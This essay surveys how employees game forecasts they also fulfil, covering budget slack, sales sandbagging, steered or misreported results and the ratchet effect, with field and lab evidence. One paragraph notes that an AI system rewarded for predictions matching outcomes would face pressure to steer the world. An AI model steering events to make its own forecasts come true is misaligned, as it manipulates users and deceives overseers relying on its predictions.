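# Gaming when workers both forecast and deliver their own results

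## When the person who predicts a result also produces it

Organisations often ask for a prediction from the same person who will then produce the result. A manager proposes next year's budget and runs the department that has to meet it. A salesperson estimates next quarter's sales and then makes them. Soviet factory directors negotiated the output plans that their own factories had to fulfil. When pay or funding depends on how the prediction and the result compare, that person can improve the comparison without helping the organisation, by shading the prediction, altering the result or misreporting it. Researchers call this gaming. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, Bevan and Hood (2006) define it as "reactive subversion" and give the example of "hitting the target and missing the point".

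Most theory on how to pay forecasters ignores the possibility that they can influence the result. A weather forecaster cannot make it rain, so an employer can pay her by a proper scoring rule, a formula that scores stated probabilities against events and pays most, on average, for stating one's real belief. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 work by McCarthy that states the usual assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person paying her can influence the event. But when a prediction can influence its own outcome, the report with the highest expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). Their forecaster affects events only through the prediction,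 as a well-known analyst might move the stock market, whereas a salesperson who forecasts her own sales can also affect them through her work.

### A salesperson and her forecast

Suppose a salesperson privately expects to sell 100 units next quarter, but could sell anywhere from 80 to 120 depending on the market. Her manager wants a forecast from her before the quarter begins.

Economists call the manager, who sets the reward, the principal, and the salesperson, who forecasts and does the work, the agent. Her private information is what she knows about her customers and her own capacity that the manager does not. She submits a forecast. The manager may adopt it as her target, the level against which he will judge her sales, or he may bargain over it first. If she expects to sell 100 units and gets a target of 85, she has 15 units of slack.

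A salesperson's private information matters because her manager cannot infer her effort from her sales. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Chen, 2005) models sales as the sum of the agent's effort, the market condition and chance. The agent learns the market condition before she decides how hard to work, while the firm sees only the total. Sales of 90 could come from little effort in a good territory or a lot of effort in a poor one. The firm would do well to judge her against what the territory can yield, but only she knows what that is, and if the firm simply asks her, Chen expects her to give the lowest forecast she can.

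The firm asks for a forecast, even though this gives the worker a chance to game it, because other people have to act before the result is in. In Chen's model, the factory must choose how much to make before anyone knows demand. It sells leftover units at a loss and covers any shortage with an expensive emergency run, so a better forecast reduces both costs. Scheele (2017), in *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm*, describes the usual division of labour, in which the sales department forecasts because it is close to the customer and the operations department decides quantities because it knows what they cost.

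A planned economy needs such forecasts even more. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, considers abolishing targets and paying each factory by what it makes instead. He thinks this might work where nobody needs to coordinate. But where one factory's output is another's input, too little can be a disaster and too much is practically worthless. Even output above the plan is of little use if nobody anticipated it. So planners need to know in advance roughly what each factory will make.

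A bad forecast therefore does damage even when the agent performs well. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, describes a regional vice-president of sales at a large beverage company who predicted far too little demand so that he could easily exceed the forecast, and who insisted that it was accurate. The operations staff believed him, and the whole region ran out of the company's core product during a holiday season.

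### Three reward rules

Whether the agent forecasts too high or too low depends on how the forecast affects her reward. Suppose the market will take 80, 100 or 120 units, each equally likely, and the salesperson learns which only as the quarter unfolds. She can sell less than the market will take by making fewer calls, but she cannot sell more. The table gives her average reward for three possible forecasts, assuming she then chooses her effort to maximize her reward.

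| Reward rule | Forecast 80 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of $10 for each unit sold above the forecast | $200 | $67 | $0 |
| Promotion budget of $5 for each unit forecast | $400 | $500 | $600 |
| Bonus of $1,000, less $20 for each unit by which sales miss the forecast in either direction | $1,000 | $867 | $600 |

Paying her for beating her forecast encourages her to forecast low. With a forecast of 80, she earns nothing in the weak market, $200 in the middling one and $400 in the strong one. A forecast of 60 would earn her even more, and the only limit is what her manager will believe. Weitzman describes the same motive in a Soviet enterprise manager. A lower target makes the manager's bonus easier to earn, so he tries to convince his superiors that output is likely to be small.

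When money or approval depends on a forecast, forecasters have a reason to make the request look good. For a construction project, that means forecasting high benefits and low costs. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer answered that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

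The agent may also want stock. At the pharmaceutical company that Scheele studied, product managers earned bonuses on revenue, and a higher forecast led the factories to produce more, so the managers were less likely to run out. For four example products over 48 months, forecasts made three months ahead exceeded demand by 16.2% on average. The bias across the company was milder, with about 58% of forecasts too high, where an unbiased process would give 50%. The inflated forecasts still rose and fell with demand, so they carried some information, but the planners who received them sometimes had to cancel orders, which disrupted production or left the plants with excess stock.

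The third rule in the table is a matching reward. It depends only on how close the result is to the forecast, so the agent does best to forecast a number she is sure to hit. If the salesperson forecasts 80 and stops selling at 80, she earns the full $1,000 in every market. Her forecasting looks perfect to her manager, but the firm loses a fifth of the sales it could have expected. This happens because she controls the result. If she had to sell whatever the market would take, a forecast of 100 would earn her $733 on average and a forecast of 80 only $600, so she would do best to forecast what she actually expects.

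A salesperson may face more than one of these rules at once. *The Impact of Sales Forecast Game Playing on Supply Chains* (Mello, 2009) defines forecast game playing as intentionally manipulating the forecasting process for advantage. *Gaming the forecast* (2014), a blog post by the software company SAS, summarises Mello's seven types of game, three of which closely fit the three rules. In "sandbagging", the salesperson forecasts low to keep her quota within reach. In "hedging", she forecasts high to secure product for her customers, and the post jokingly advises sending the high number only to the supply planners and the low one to sales management. In "filtering", the forecaster responds to demand that exceeds supply by predicting sales equal to whatever the firm can ship, so her accuracy looks perfect. The list is a practitioner's classification and doesn't measure how common each game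 is, but it shows that one person can have reasons to shade the same forecast both up and down.

### Four kinds of gaming and what the principal sees

With a low forecast, the agent misstates what she expects and leaves the result alone. The salesperson submits 80, sells 100, and her manager sees her beat the forecast by 25%. Once, this looks like a good quarter. If it happens quarter after quarter he has grounds for suspicion, though a cautious forecaster would leave the same record. (An inflated forecast is the mirror image, and the manager sees repeated shortfalls.)

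She may instead deliver less than she could. Suppose her target is 100 and a strong market would let her sell 120. She stops at 105 because she expects her manager to base her next target on this quarter's figure. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove on the Soviet version: "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Weitzman distinguishes this from forecasting low, which distorts what the enterprise tells the planners about its capacity rather than what it makes. The manager sees a run of modest successes but no record of the 15 units she could have sold.

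In a steered result, the agent changes the actual outcome, through effort, timing or choice of work, to match the forecast. Suppose the salesperson has forecast 100 units and is heading for 92. She offers customers a discount for ordering early, which moves eight units forward from next quarter. The sales are genuine and the total is exactly 100, but the firm has given away the discount and she starts the next quarter eight units down. Her manager sees a result that matches the forecast, perhaps with a suspicious number of orders in the last week. Jensen reports a costlier case, in which managers at a heavy equipment manufacturer shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and finished assembling them in a warehouse near the customer. This let them book the sale in the quarter they needed, but it lowered the company's profit.

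Steering can also push a result down, as when the salesperson stops at 80 under the matching reward or a manager delays revenue because he has reached the ceiling on his bonus. To an observer, this looks much like holding back under the ratchet effect. But an agent who steers wants this period's reward, while one responding to the ratchet effect wants to keep the next target from rising. They also need different remedies, since a promise not to raise future targets would not remove the incentive created by a bonus ceiling.

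Finally, the agent can misreport the result. The salesperson sells 92 and writes down 100. In one of Jensen's cases, managers shipped fruit baskets that weighed exactly as much as their product and booked them as sales. The manager sees the same figure that honest work or steering would have produced, so he has to check other evidence, such as payments received or stock in the warehouse.

Bevan and Hood make a similar point about hospitals and other public services. When an organisation reports that it has met its targets, a principal who does not know how many of his agents are inclined to game cannot tell from the figures whether the organisation really succeeded, succeeded only on what is measured by neglecting what isn't, met the targets in a way that defeated their purpose, or manipulated the data. Their example of the third case concerns English family doctors, who were supposed to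 see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter complained to Tony Blair that many practices had responded by refusing to book appointments any further ahead.

### Honest error, caution and self-fulfilling forecasts

Forecasts can miss in the same direction every time without any gaming. Optimism bias, the tendency to expect too much of one's own plans, makes people underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, but people also do this deliberately to win funding. In 2003 Flyvbjerg and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argued in the *Harvard Business Review* over which of the two explains cost overruns. Flyvbjerg held that honest forecasters would have learned from decades of overruns. Kahneman and his co-author Dan Lovallo doubted that people, even experts, learn from mistakes so reliably. By Flyvbjerg's account, he and Kahneman later agreed that both causes operate,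 and that deliberate distortion matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise. That is plausible, but it means that forecasting results too high does not by itself prove gaming. Forecasts that are too low are easier to interpret, because optimism would have raised them.

Caution is the more likely innocent explanation for a low number. The salesperson may submit 80 because she thinks she is being asked how many units she can promise, and 80 is the most she can deliver in every market. If her manager understands the number that way, she has hidden nothing and he can plan around it. She is gaming if she presents 80 as what she expects. Risk aversion has a similar effect. A risk-averse enterprise picks a lower target even under the Soviet bonus formula that Weitzman analysed, which he thought would draw out honest targets.

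A forecast can also bring about its own result without the forecaster intending it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose five times between taking one box and taking two, and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The predictions followed a fixed policy. When the AI always predicted two boxes, its accuracy rose significantly over the rounds because participants changed their behaviour. Its accuracy stayed about the same when it always predicted one. Similarly, an honest sales forecast of 120 may lead the factory to make more, and sales may rise because the product is always in stock. The salesperson is gaming if she inflates her forecast because she is counting on this effect, as Scheele's product managers seem to have done.

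An AI system is in the same position when it recommends something, can affect what follows, and is rewarded if events agree with the recommendation. Developers can already train a system on what happens after it gives advice. In *RLHS* (2025), a chatbot makes a recommendation, a user acts, and an evaluator scores the chatbot after seeing a simulated outcome, although the score measures the user's satisfaction rather than agreement with a forecast. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns that when the outcomes are real and the goal is accurate prediction, training on them would create pressure to steer the world.

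## Low forecasts in budgets and sales estimates

Accounting researchers have studied shaded forecasts mostly in participative budgeting, where a manager helps set the budget that her superiors later hold her to. In a cost budget, she gets slack by forecasting high instead of low. If she expects to spend $900,000 and gets a budget of $1 million, she has $100,000 of slack. According to Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, an understated target can raise her bonus or let her team work less hard, while an overstated cost gives her money to spend on perquisites or on making the year's work easier.

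### One company's budget, May to November

Jensen describes one company's annual budget calendar. In mid-May the chief financial officer and the chief strategy officer choose a company-wide profit target by working backwards from Wall Street analysts' estimates. In early June each division head submits a forecast for the coming year. She wants a number low enough that she will very likely reach it, but not so low that it infuriates the chief executive. The forecasts add up to much less than the company target, and the division heads spend the next month explaining why they cannot earn more. In July they bargain with the chief executive over who will make up the difference, and the better negotiators take on much less of it.

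The divisions then spend the summer repeating the exercise with the business units below them. In many units, as much as 60% of expenses come from other departments, so a unit manager can gain more by negotiating down a colleague's charges than by increasing revenue. In September, the units present their plans to senior management and dwell on the reasons they might fall short. A more convincing presentation makes senior managers more likely to lower the target. The board approves the budget in November.

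A division head can get an easier target by forecasting low in June. Suppose the company wants $100 million from two divisions, and each head privately expects to earn $50 million. One forecasts $50 million and the other $40 million. The chief executive cannot tell who is forecasting low, so he covers the missing $10 million by adding $5 million to each forecast. The honest head gets a target of $55 million, which she expects to miss, and the other gets a target of $45 million. The targets add up to the $100 million the company wants, so its budget looks sound, but the honest head now has a reason to forecast lower next year.

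Some of the final targets at Jensen's company were hard to meet. Over five years, net income was the only budgeted figure the company achieved. Revenues and expenses were off by at least 10%. Revenues usually fell short, so managers cut research and investment to reach the profit figure that their bonuses depended on. A manager who forecasts low can still end up with a hard target if her superiors started from an ambitious one.

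The bargaining also delayed useful work. A unit's strongest argument for a lower target was the cost of a long-term project that it might otherwise defer. One division needed to re-engineer a product for security reasons before the end of 1999. For five years it cited the project as a reason to lower its target, but senior managers refused and nobody started the work. In 1998 the division had $30 million in fraud costs, about half of which the project could have prevented.

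### How a salesperson lowers her quota

A quota is a sales target, usually with a bonus attached. The salesperson from the earlier example expects to sell 100 units but might sell only 80 in a weak market. Under a common plan that Jensen describes, her bonus starts when she reaches 80% of her target and grows until she reaches 120%. With a target of 100, selling 100 units puts her halfway between the smallest bonus and the largest. With a target of 85, the same sales put her 94% of the way up. If the market is weak and she sells 80, she is still about a third of the way up with the lower target, instead of at the bottom.

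To get the target of 85, she needs to justify a low forecast with reasons her manager cannot easily check. She might leave out an order that a customer has promised her informally, or exaggerate the effect of a competitor's price cut. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents’ Behavior?*, reports that salespeople and their managers may misrepresent the quality of a territory to influence the forecasts that firms use to set quotas. Many firms ask salespeople to log each deal in a shared database, but this is a limited check on forecasts because the salespeople enter the data themselves, and people Benson interviewed said that some misstate how far a deal has progressed.

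Her manager will probably expect some shading. Suppose he adds 10% to every forecast. She then has to submit 77 to get her target of 85, while a colleague who honestly submits 100 gets a target of 110. Jensen thinks superiors generally overstate what their subordinates can achieve to offset the understatement. Nobody at any level then has a reason to give an accurate number. The manager loses information because some people shade more than others and he does not know who. If everyone shaded by the same proportion, he could simply reverse it.

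Budgeted costs can escalate in the same way. An article from Columbia Business School on across-the-board budget cuts warns that repeated cuts encourage divisions to pad their expenses and hide spare headcount, until nobody can trust the budget. A division head who expects a 10% cut will offset it by requesting about 11% more than she needs.

### What surveys and sales records show

Researchers first learned about slack largely by asking managers. In *The impact of people on budgets* (1970, reprinted in 2019), Schiff and Lewin argued that managers can best achieve their personal goals with a slack budget and will therefore use their influence over the budget to get one. *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization* (Schatzberg and Stevens, 2008) cites two later field studies that support this. In a 1973 study by Onsi, 80% of middle managers said that they bargained for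 slack, and top managers said that they had at least a rough idea how much there was. Merchant's 1989 study of profit-centre managers found that corporations allowed slack as a reward for superior performance.

Such studies show that padding is common but not how large it is. To measure slack, a researcher has to know what the manager really expected, and outside a laboratory only the manager knows that. *Approaches and Questions to Measurements of Budgetary Slack* (Ito, 2015) reviews half a century of attempts, some based on managers' own judgements and others on objective proxies, and concludes that researchers still have no agreed method.

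Benson avoids part of this problem by looking for changes in targets that suit the person making them. The data, from a company that sells software for calculating sales pay, cover 7,492 sales managers and 61,092 of their immediate subordinates at 244 firms between January 2008 and October 2011. A sales manager typically has her own quota, which depends on her team's combined sales, and she can change her subordinates' quotas during the year. Firms usually tell managers to lower a quota only for reasons outside the salesperson's control, but the manager knows the territory better than the firm and can judge for herself whether such a reason exists.

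Suppose a sales manager is just short of her own quota in the tenth month of the year. One of her salespeople has fallen so far behind that he has stopped trying, or is saving his nearly closed deals for next year. If she lowers his quota, he could earn a bonus again, so he has a reason to sell now. This helps her reach her own quota, but it also teaches her team to expect easier targets later.

To see how often this happens, Benson estimated how likely a downward change would be if managers close to their quotas behaved like those further away. He then compared the estimate with what the managers close to their quotas actually did. The difference accounted for 13% of the downward changes in the tenth and eleventh months, with a standard error of one percentage point. The pattern did not appear in the twelfth month.

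Managers close to their quotas also kept weak salespeople for longer. In the last quarter of the year, the monthly turnover of poor performers was 5.6% when the manager needed their sales to reach her quota. It was 18.6% when she would miss the quota even with their sales, and 22.2% when she would reach it without them. In the first month of the new year, turnover rose among the poor performers whose sales she had needed.

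This is good evidence that managers use their discretion over targets for their own benefit, because there is no obvious reason for a salesperson's bad luck to cluster around his manager's bonus threshold. It is only indirect evidence about forecasts, because the records show changes in quotas but not what anyone privately expected to sell. The 13% figure also does not imply that the other 87% of reductions were honest, since Benson's method detects only reductions that helped a manager reach her own quota.

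### Why people pad less than they could

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what a participant can produce, or estimates it from earlier rounds, and can compare this with the budget she submits. Researchers usually express slack as the share of expected output that she leaves out of the budget. If she earns a bonus for every unit above her budget and nobody can reject the budget, she makes the most money by submitting zero, or 100% slack. Participants seldom go that far. Church and colleagues note that people built in much less slack than would have earned them the most, both in early experiments on productive capacity, such as one by Young in 1985, and in later ones on costs.

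Evans, Hannan, Krishnan and Moser (2001) ran the best-known of the cost experiments. A participant playing a manager learns the true cost of production and asks headquarters for the money to cover it. Headquarters knows only the range of possible costs and approves any request within that range. The manager keeps whatever she does not need. Evans and colleagues found that participants often gave up money to submit honest or partly honest reports, and that they did not lie more when lying paid more.

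Other results are less encouraging. Baiman and Lewis found in 1989 that people would lie for even a tiny payment, though Gibson, writing about experiments on truth-telling, counts this among only a few such findings. *Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It* reports that stronger incentive pay made participants less truthful, which conflicts with what Evans and colleagues found about the effect of money. Honest peers made participants more truthful, but had less influence when the incentives were strong.

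It is unclear how far these experimental results apply to a manager with a large bonus at stake. *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* (Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, 2011), for instance, analysed an experiment in which students earned about $9 for an hour's work. The experiments show that many people will give up some pay to be honest, but an employer cannot use them to estimate how much.

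Hobson and colleagues studied what people think of budget padding after they have done it. Their participants, 104 students on accounting courses, turned two-digit numbers into letters in three-minute rounds and set a budget before each round. The instructions said that the company wanted budgets to equal the participants' own forecasts. Half of the students earned $1.35 a round plus five cents for each unit above their budget, so they could earn more by setting it low. By the last round, their budgets were 41% below what they could expect to produce. The other half, whose pay formula rewarded accurate budgets, set theirs only 4% below.

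Afterwards, 65% of the students whose pay encouraged padding said it would have been unethical to set a budget significantly below their forecast, compared with 35% in the other group. The first group had also padded more, so its members were not simply excusing what they had done. Hobson and colleagues conclude that the pay formula made the students see a moral question because it set their interests against honesty. Students who scored high on traditional values or empathy in a personality questionnaire were also more likely to condemn padding. Stevens had found in 2002 that the students in the first group who thought padding unethical did less of it.

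Honesty therefore depends partly on the setting, and employers cannot secure it through hiring alone. The same person may see a low budget as a lie in one setting and a normal opening bid in another. According to Hobson and colleagues, participants are more likely to see a moral issue when the instructions ask for a truthful budget, and less likely when they are dividing a known sum with another player. Budget season at Jensen's company looked much more like the second situation.

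### What makes people pad more

A manager can pad because she knows things her superior doesn't, so she should have less room to pad when her superior knows more. In an experiment with students, Abdel-Rahim and Stevens (2018) found that a more precise information system made managers' reports more honest, though the effect was weaker when the system's accuracy was low. This suggests that a firm can reduce padding by learning more about its departments, even if it never knows as much as their managers do.

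Experiments have also linked slack to people's attitudes to risk. A worker who dislikes uncertain pay wants a low target partly because one bad quarter will not then cost her the bonus. She would want some slack even if it did not raise her average pay. But if her manager may reject the forecast, her dislike of risk can lead her to build in less slack, because a very low forecast is also risky.

People also lie more readily when others share the benefit. Church and colleagues gave one participant the role of a division manager who requested money for production costs, and another the role of her assistant, who had no say in the request. In some conditions the manager kept all of the slack, and in others she shared it with the assistant. Managers reported less honestly when they shared. The researchers argue that a manager who benefits her colleagues can tell herself that she is helping the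 team. It made no difference whether the assistant knew that the manager had misreported.

In a second experiment, the assistant could tell the manager which kind of report he preferred. Managers who learned that their assistant wanted a truthful report were more honest than those whose assistant wanted the most money or those who heard nothing. The first experiment points to a risk for firms that pay group bonuses to teams, because a low target then benefits everyone who works for the person submitting it. The second suggests that colleagues who speak up for honesty can reduce that risk.

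An instruction from a superior may alone be enough to make employees add slack to a budget. Davis, DeZoort and Kopp (2006) put management accountants under pressure from a superior to add slack against an explicit company policy, and almost half complied. Those who complied felt less responsible for the budget than those who refused, although most participants described creating slack as unfair and contrary to their duties.

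### Letting the manager refuse the budget

One remedy is to let the superior refuse a low budget. Schatzberg and Stevens tested this with 96 MBA students in pairs. One student played a producer, who submitted a budget and privately chose high or low effort, and the other played her manager. Output was either 4 or 10 units. High effort raised the chance of 10 units from one in three to two in three, but cost the producer 20 cents instead of 5. She earned 60 cents plus 5 cents for each unit above her budget, so she did best with a budget of zero and low effort. The manager earned 20 cents per unit, minus the producer's pay. All the students played both roles over at least 40 rounds, so they had a good idea of what a producer could be expected to make.

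Experienced producers left 91% of expected output out of their budgets when managers had to accept every budget, and 40% when managers could refuse. Managers refused about a third of budgets, and each refusal left both players with 50 cents for the round. If everyone had been purely selfish, producers would have chosen low effort and slack of about 33%, the most a manager could accept without earning less than by refusing. Managers therefore tolerated slightly more slack than purely selfish managers would have.

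Schatzberg and Stevens argue that this generosity benefited managers. Managers who allowed more slack expected more effort from their producers and, on average, got it. The researchers calculate that a manager could expect about 59 cents a round, compared with the 50 cents predicted if both acted selfishly, and that the producer lost nothing.

But this calculation assumes that the manager accepts every budget, in which case the two players together would earn about $1.24 a round. Allowing for refusals, the total falls to about $1.16. When managers could not refuse, it was about $1.23, because producers worked nearly as hard and no pair lost a round to a refusal. On these figures, the power to refuse raised managers' average earnings from about 44 cents to 56, but it reduced producers' earnings by more.

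The remedy also depends on the manager recognising a low budget. The students had played both roles and knew roughly what to expect. The top managers in Onsi's survey may also have known this, but the operations staff at Jensen's beverage company did not, and they believed the vice-president's low forecast.

Letting superiors reject budgets may also weaken honesty as a restraint on slack. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008) asked some participants to state their costs as a fact instead of requesting a budget. This reduced slack when the subordinate had the final word, but made no significant difference when the superior could reject the budget. Perhaps people who expect to bargain no longer feel that they are making a factual claim. A firm that relies on rejecting budgets therefore needs managers who know the work well, because their subordinates may feel less bound to be honest.

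### The case for some slack

Hobson and colleagues acknowledge a tradition, associated with the organisation theorists Cyert and March, that treats slack as a way to absorb shocks. A plant manager with some room in her budget can repair a broken machine without waiting for headquarters to approve the money. Church and colleagues add that a firm may have to allow some slack to persuade managers to reveal what they know. If a manager who admits that she could produce more always gets a target that takes away the whole benefit, she will keep quiet. The extra effort that Schatzberg and Stevens observed is another serious reason not to remove all slack from every budget.

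These reasons justify having a reserve more than hiding one. Suppose ten departments face unpredictable costs, each with a standard deviation of $100,000, and each hides a cushion of that size, tying up $1 million in total. If the shocks are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $316,000, so a single shared reserve of that amount would protect the company as a whole to the same degree. Sharing would save nothing if one recession hit all ten departments at once. Headquarters can set up a shared reserve only if departments tell it how uncertain their costs are, and padded budgets hide that information. Jensen's main objection to padding is similar, since a hidden cushion also misleads the other departments that plan around the budget.

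Open insurance can also be misused. The quota reductions that Benson studied were supposed to protect salespeople from bad luck, but managers used some of them to reach their own targets. Jensen believes that the overall cost of padding is very large but concedes that no good aggregate estimate exists. In Libby and Lindsay's 2010 survey of North American companies, 94% of those that used budgets for control had no plans to abandon them. The defence of slack is most convincing when superiors know roughly how much there is, as Onsi's top managers said they did, because they can plan around it. The defence is weak when other people believe the forecast and act on it.

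### When managers forecast too high

Forecasts are biased upward instead when approval depends on them, as it did for Flyvbjerg's construction projects. Suppose headquarters funds any project that promises a return of at least 10%. A manager who expects 7% has a reason to forecast 12%. Once she has the money, she wants a low revenue target if the project's revenue will count towards her bonus. She may therefore forecast high sales for a product in her request for capital and low sales for it in her operating budget a few months later. Headquarters could compare the two documents, which is one of the easier checks to make.

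It could also keep a record of how her earlier projects turned out, but *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that this would make her more honest. In the experiment, players with private information dealt repeatedly with others who lacked it, with investment at stake. The uninformed players could detect some lies afterwards, but other lies remained deniable. When informed players had reputations to protect, they switched to deniable lies and were no more honest overall. A manager bidding for capital can also tell many deniable lies. If she invented a signed contract, she could be found out, but nobody can later prove that she did not believe her estimate of demand in ten years' time.

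Pressure from superiors can also push ordinary sales forecasts up. Jensen describes a lawsuit by Nina Aversano, who ran North American sales at the telecommunications company Lucent. She alleged that the chief executive forced her to retire after she warned him that his growth projections were too high and presented material showing that her region would miss its 2001 targets. Managers who see a colleague lose her job over a low forecast have a reason to submit a high one, even if their bonus plan rewards them for forecasting low.

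## Holding back good results so that the next target stays low

If a salesperson with an easy target sells too much, her manager may raise the target. The ratchet effect occurs when she holds back sales to avoid this. Economists call raising targets after good results "target ratcheting." A firm can ratchet its targets without anyone holding back, and much of the dispute over the evidence depends on this difference.

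Early discussions of the effect concerned Soviet factories, but Bhaskar (2014) notes that it also arises in capitalist firms. *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field* (Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete, 2025) quotes a worker from a 1931 study by Mathewson. She said that the more her superiors found they could get out of her, the more they expected, so she had learned "never to work at anything like full capacity".

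### A two-year example

Suppose the salesperson will stay for two years. She can sell 90 units a year at her ordinary pace, and each sale beyond that takes more work than the one before. The first extra sale is worth the effort if it earns her at least $1, the second if it earns her at least $2, and so on. Her bonus is $10 for each unit above her target, which starts at 85. If the target never changed, she would sell 100 units a year, because the tenth extra sale is the last one for which $10 is enough.

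Now suppose her manager raises next year's target by half of this year's surplus. An extra sale this year still earns her $10, but it raises next year's target by half a unit, which cuts next year's bonus by $5. The sale is worth only $5 to her overall, so she stops after five extra sales, at 95 units. In the second year she has no later target to keep low, so she sells 100 units however many she sold in the first.

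| | Sells 100 in year one | Stops at 95 in year one |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus in year one | $150 | $100 |
| Cost of extra effort in year one | $55 | $15 |
| Target in year two | 92.5 | 90 |
| Bonus in year two | $75 | $100 |
| Cost of extra effort in year two | $55 | $55 |
| Bonuses less effort over both years | $115 | $130 |

By holding back she gains $15, and the firm loses five sales.

In general, let *b* be the bonus per unit and λ the fraction of the surplus that the manager adds to the next target, and let a dollar next year be worth δ dollars to her today. An extra sale is worth *b*(1 − δλ) to her, and she stops selling when the effort of the next sale outweighs that amount. In the example, an extra sale is worth 10 × (1 − 1 × 0.5) = 5. Bojilov and colleagues use essentially this condition to predict that sales fall as ratcheting increases.

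### From a fixed rule to a planner who cannot promise

The condition comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's 1980 paper *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, which models an enterprise that faces the choice over many periods while a planner adjusts its target by a fixed rule. A longer horizon makes the problem worse. If the salesperson stays on, an extra unit sold this year raises next year's target by half a unit, the target after that by a quarter, then by an eighth, and so on, for a total of one unit. At an interest rate of 10%, the bonuses she would lose are worth about $8.33 today, so the $10 bonus for an extra sale is worth only about $1.67 to her, and she would make one extra sale a year instead of ten.

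Weitzman took the planner's rule as given. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought it more realistic to assume that planners do not commit to a rule. In their model, a planner sets a factory's pay terms for one year, sees what it produces, and can then set new terms for the second year. The director knows whether the factory is highly productive, but the planner does not.

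If the planner learns that the factory is productive, he will offer second-year terms that barely make production worthwhile, because he would rather spend the money elsewhere. If he thinks it may be unproductive, he has to offer terms that even an unproductive factory could accept, and the director of a productive one profits from them. She can therefore gain by producing as little in the first year as an unproductive factory would.

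Whether the director of a productive factory hides her capacity depends on how much first-year pay she loses by doing so. Suppose hiding it would gain her 30 roubles in the second year if every director produced little, since the planner would then learn nothing from low output. If he instead took low output as proof that a factory was unproductive, she would gain 50. She always hides her capacity if this costs her less than 30 roubles, and never does if it costs more than 50. If the cost is between 30 and 50, she hides it some of the time, and the planner is only partly convinced that a factory with low output is unproductive.

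A higher first-year bonus usually makes hiding good results more expensive, so the planner may have to pay more per unit in the first year than he would if the relationship lasted only one year. Freixas and colleagues also find cases where his best choice is to set first-year terms that an unproductive factory cannot accept, so that the director of a productive factory could hide only by producing nothing. They note that other pay schemes, such as the bonus formula of the 1971 Soviet reform, have the same problem. Laffont and Tirole (1988) argued that a model with only two levels of productivity understates the importance of hiding, and allowed for a continuous range.

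Managers under a ratchet produce below capacity only under certain conditions, as Bain, Miller and colleagues (1987) show in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*. In their model, the manager gets a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it. If the salesperson needs every possible sale to reach this year's target, she would lose the whole bonus by holding back, and a lower target next year may not make up for it. Bain and colleagues also show that a planner can use the ratchet to make managers reveal how fast average capacity is growing, so raising targets after good results can have a benefit as well as a drawback.

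### Evidence that people hold back

In 1999 Cooper, Kagel, Lo and Gu produced the effect in a laboratory experiment with Chinese students and managers. According to Brahm and Poblete's *Incentives and Ratcheting in a Multiproduct Firm*, participants worked harder when their pay rewarded it, but gradually cut their output once good results began to bring tougher terms. They cut it much faster when the researchers had led them to expect strong ratcheting.

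How much workers hold back also depends on whether they can find work elsewhere. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval found that participants restricted their output substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, but hardly at all when there was. A salesperson whose good results attract offers from other firms has less to fear from a higher target.

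Some of the clearest evidence from real work comes from tree planters paid a piece rate. In *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm* (2014), Bellemare and Shearer varied what the planters expected to happen to the rate. Some heard that it would rise if average productivity was low in the first few days, and others heard that an unusually high rate would fall if they earned too much. Bojilov and colleagues report that the planters reduced their effort by around 20%. The employer threatened to change the piece rate rather than a target, but the planters had the same reason to hold back.

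Records from ordinary firms are harder to interpret. Bouwens and Kroos (2011), in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, studied retail store managers whose sales targets depended on their previous year's sales. Managers who had done well in the first three quarters reduced their sales activity in the fourth, and those who did so were more likely to beat the next year's target. The ratchet effect predicts this pattern, but a lucky run that ended after the third quarter could also produce some of it, because weaker fourth-quarter sales would lead to an easier target whether or not the manager had planned it.

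Large American companies show a similar pattern. Kim, Matějka and Park (2023), in *Economic Determinants and Consequences of Performance Target Difficulty*, collected the earnings targets of 630 firms from 2006 to 2014. Unusually good third quarters often preceded unusually weak fourth quarters, especially when the annual target was neither very easy nor very hard. Chief executives may have been trying to keep next year's target low. But the figures are reported earnings, which executives can lower through accounting choices without selling any less.

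#### The Chilean drinks company

Brahm and Poblete changed sales goals in a field experiment at CCU, a large Chilean drinks company. The experiment covered 53 salespeople whose pay depended on their monthly sales as a percentage of their goal for each type of product. In August 2013, the company raised the wine goal by 15% and lowered the spirits goal by 15% in two regions, and did the reverse in two others. In September, each pair of regions got the opposite changes.

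A lower goal makes each sale more valuable. One bottle is 1% of a goal of 100 bottles, but about 1.2% of a goal of 85. A salesperson who thinks only about this month should therefore put more effort into the product whose goal has fallen. She has less reason to do so if she expects her supervisor to raise the goal again as soon as she beats it. Brahm and Poblete used 25 months of earlier records to estimate each supervisor's ratcheting rate, the share of any surplus that the supervisor added to the next goal. The rates averaged 60% and ranged from 13% to 100%.

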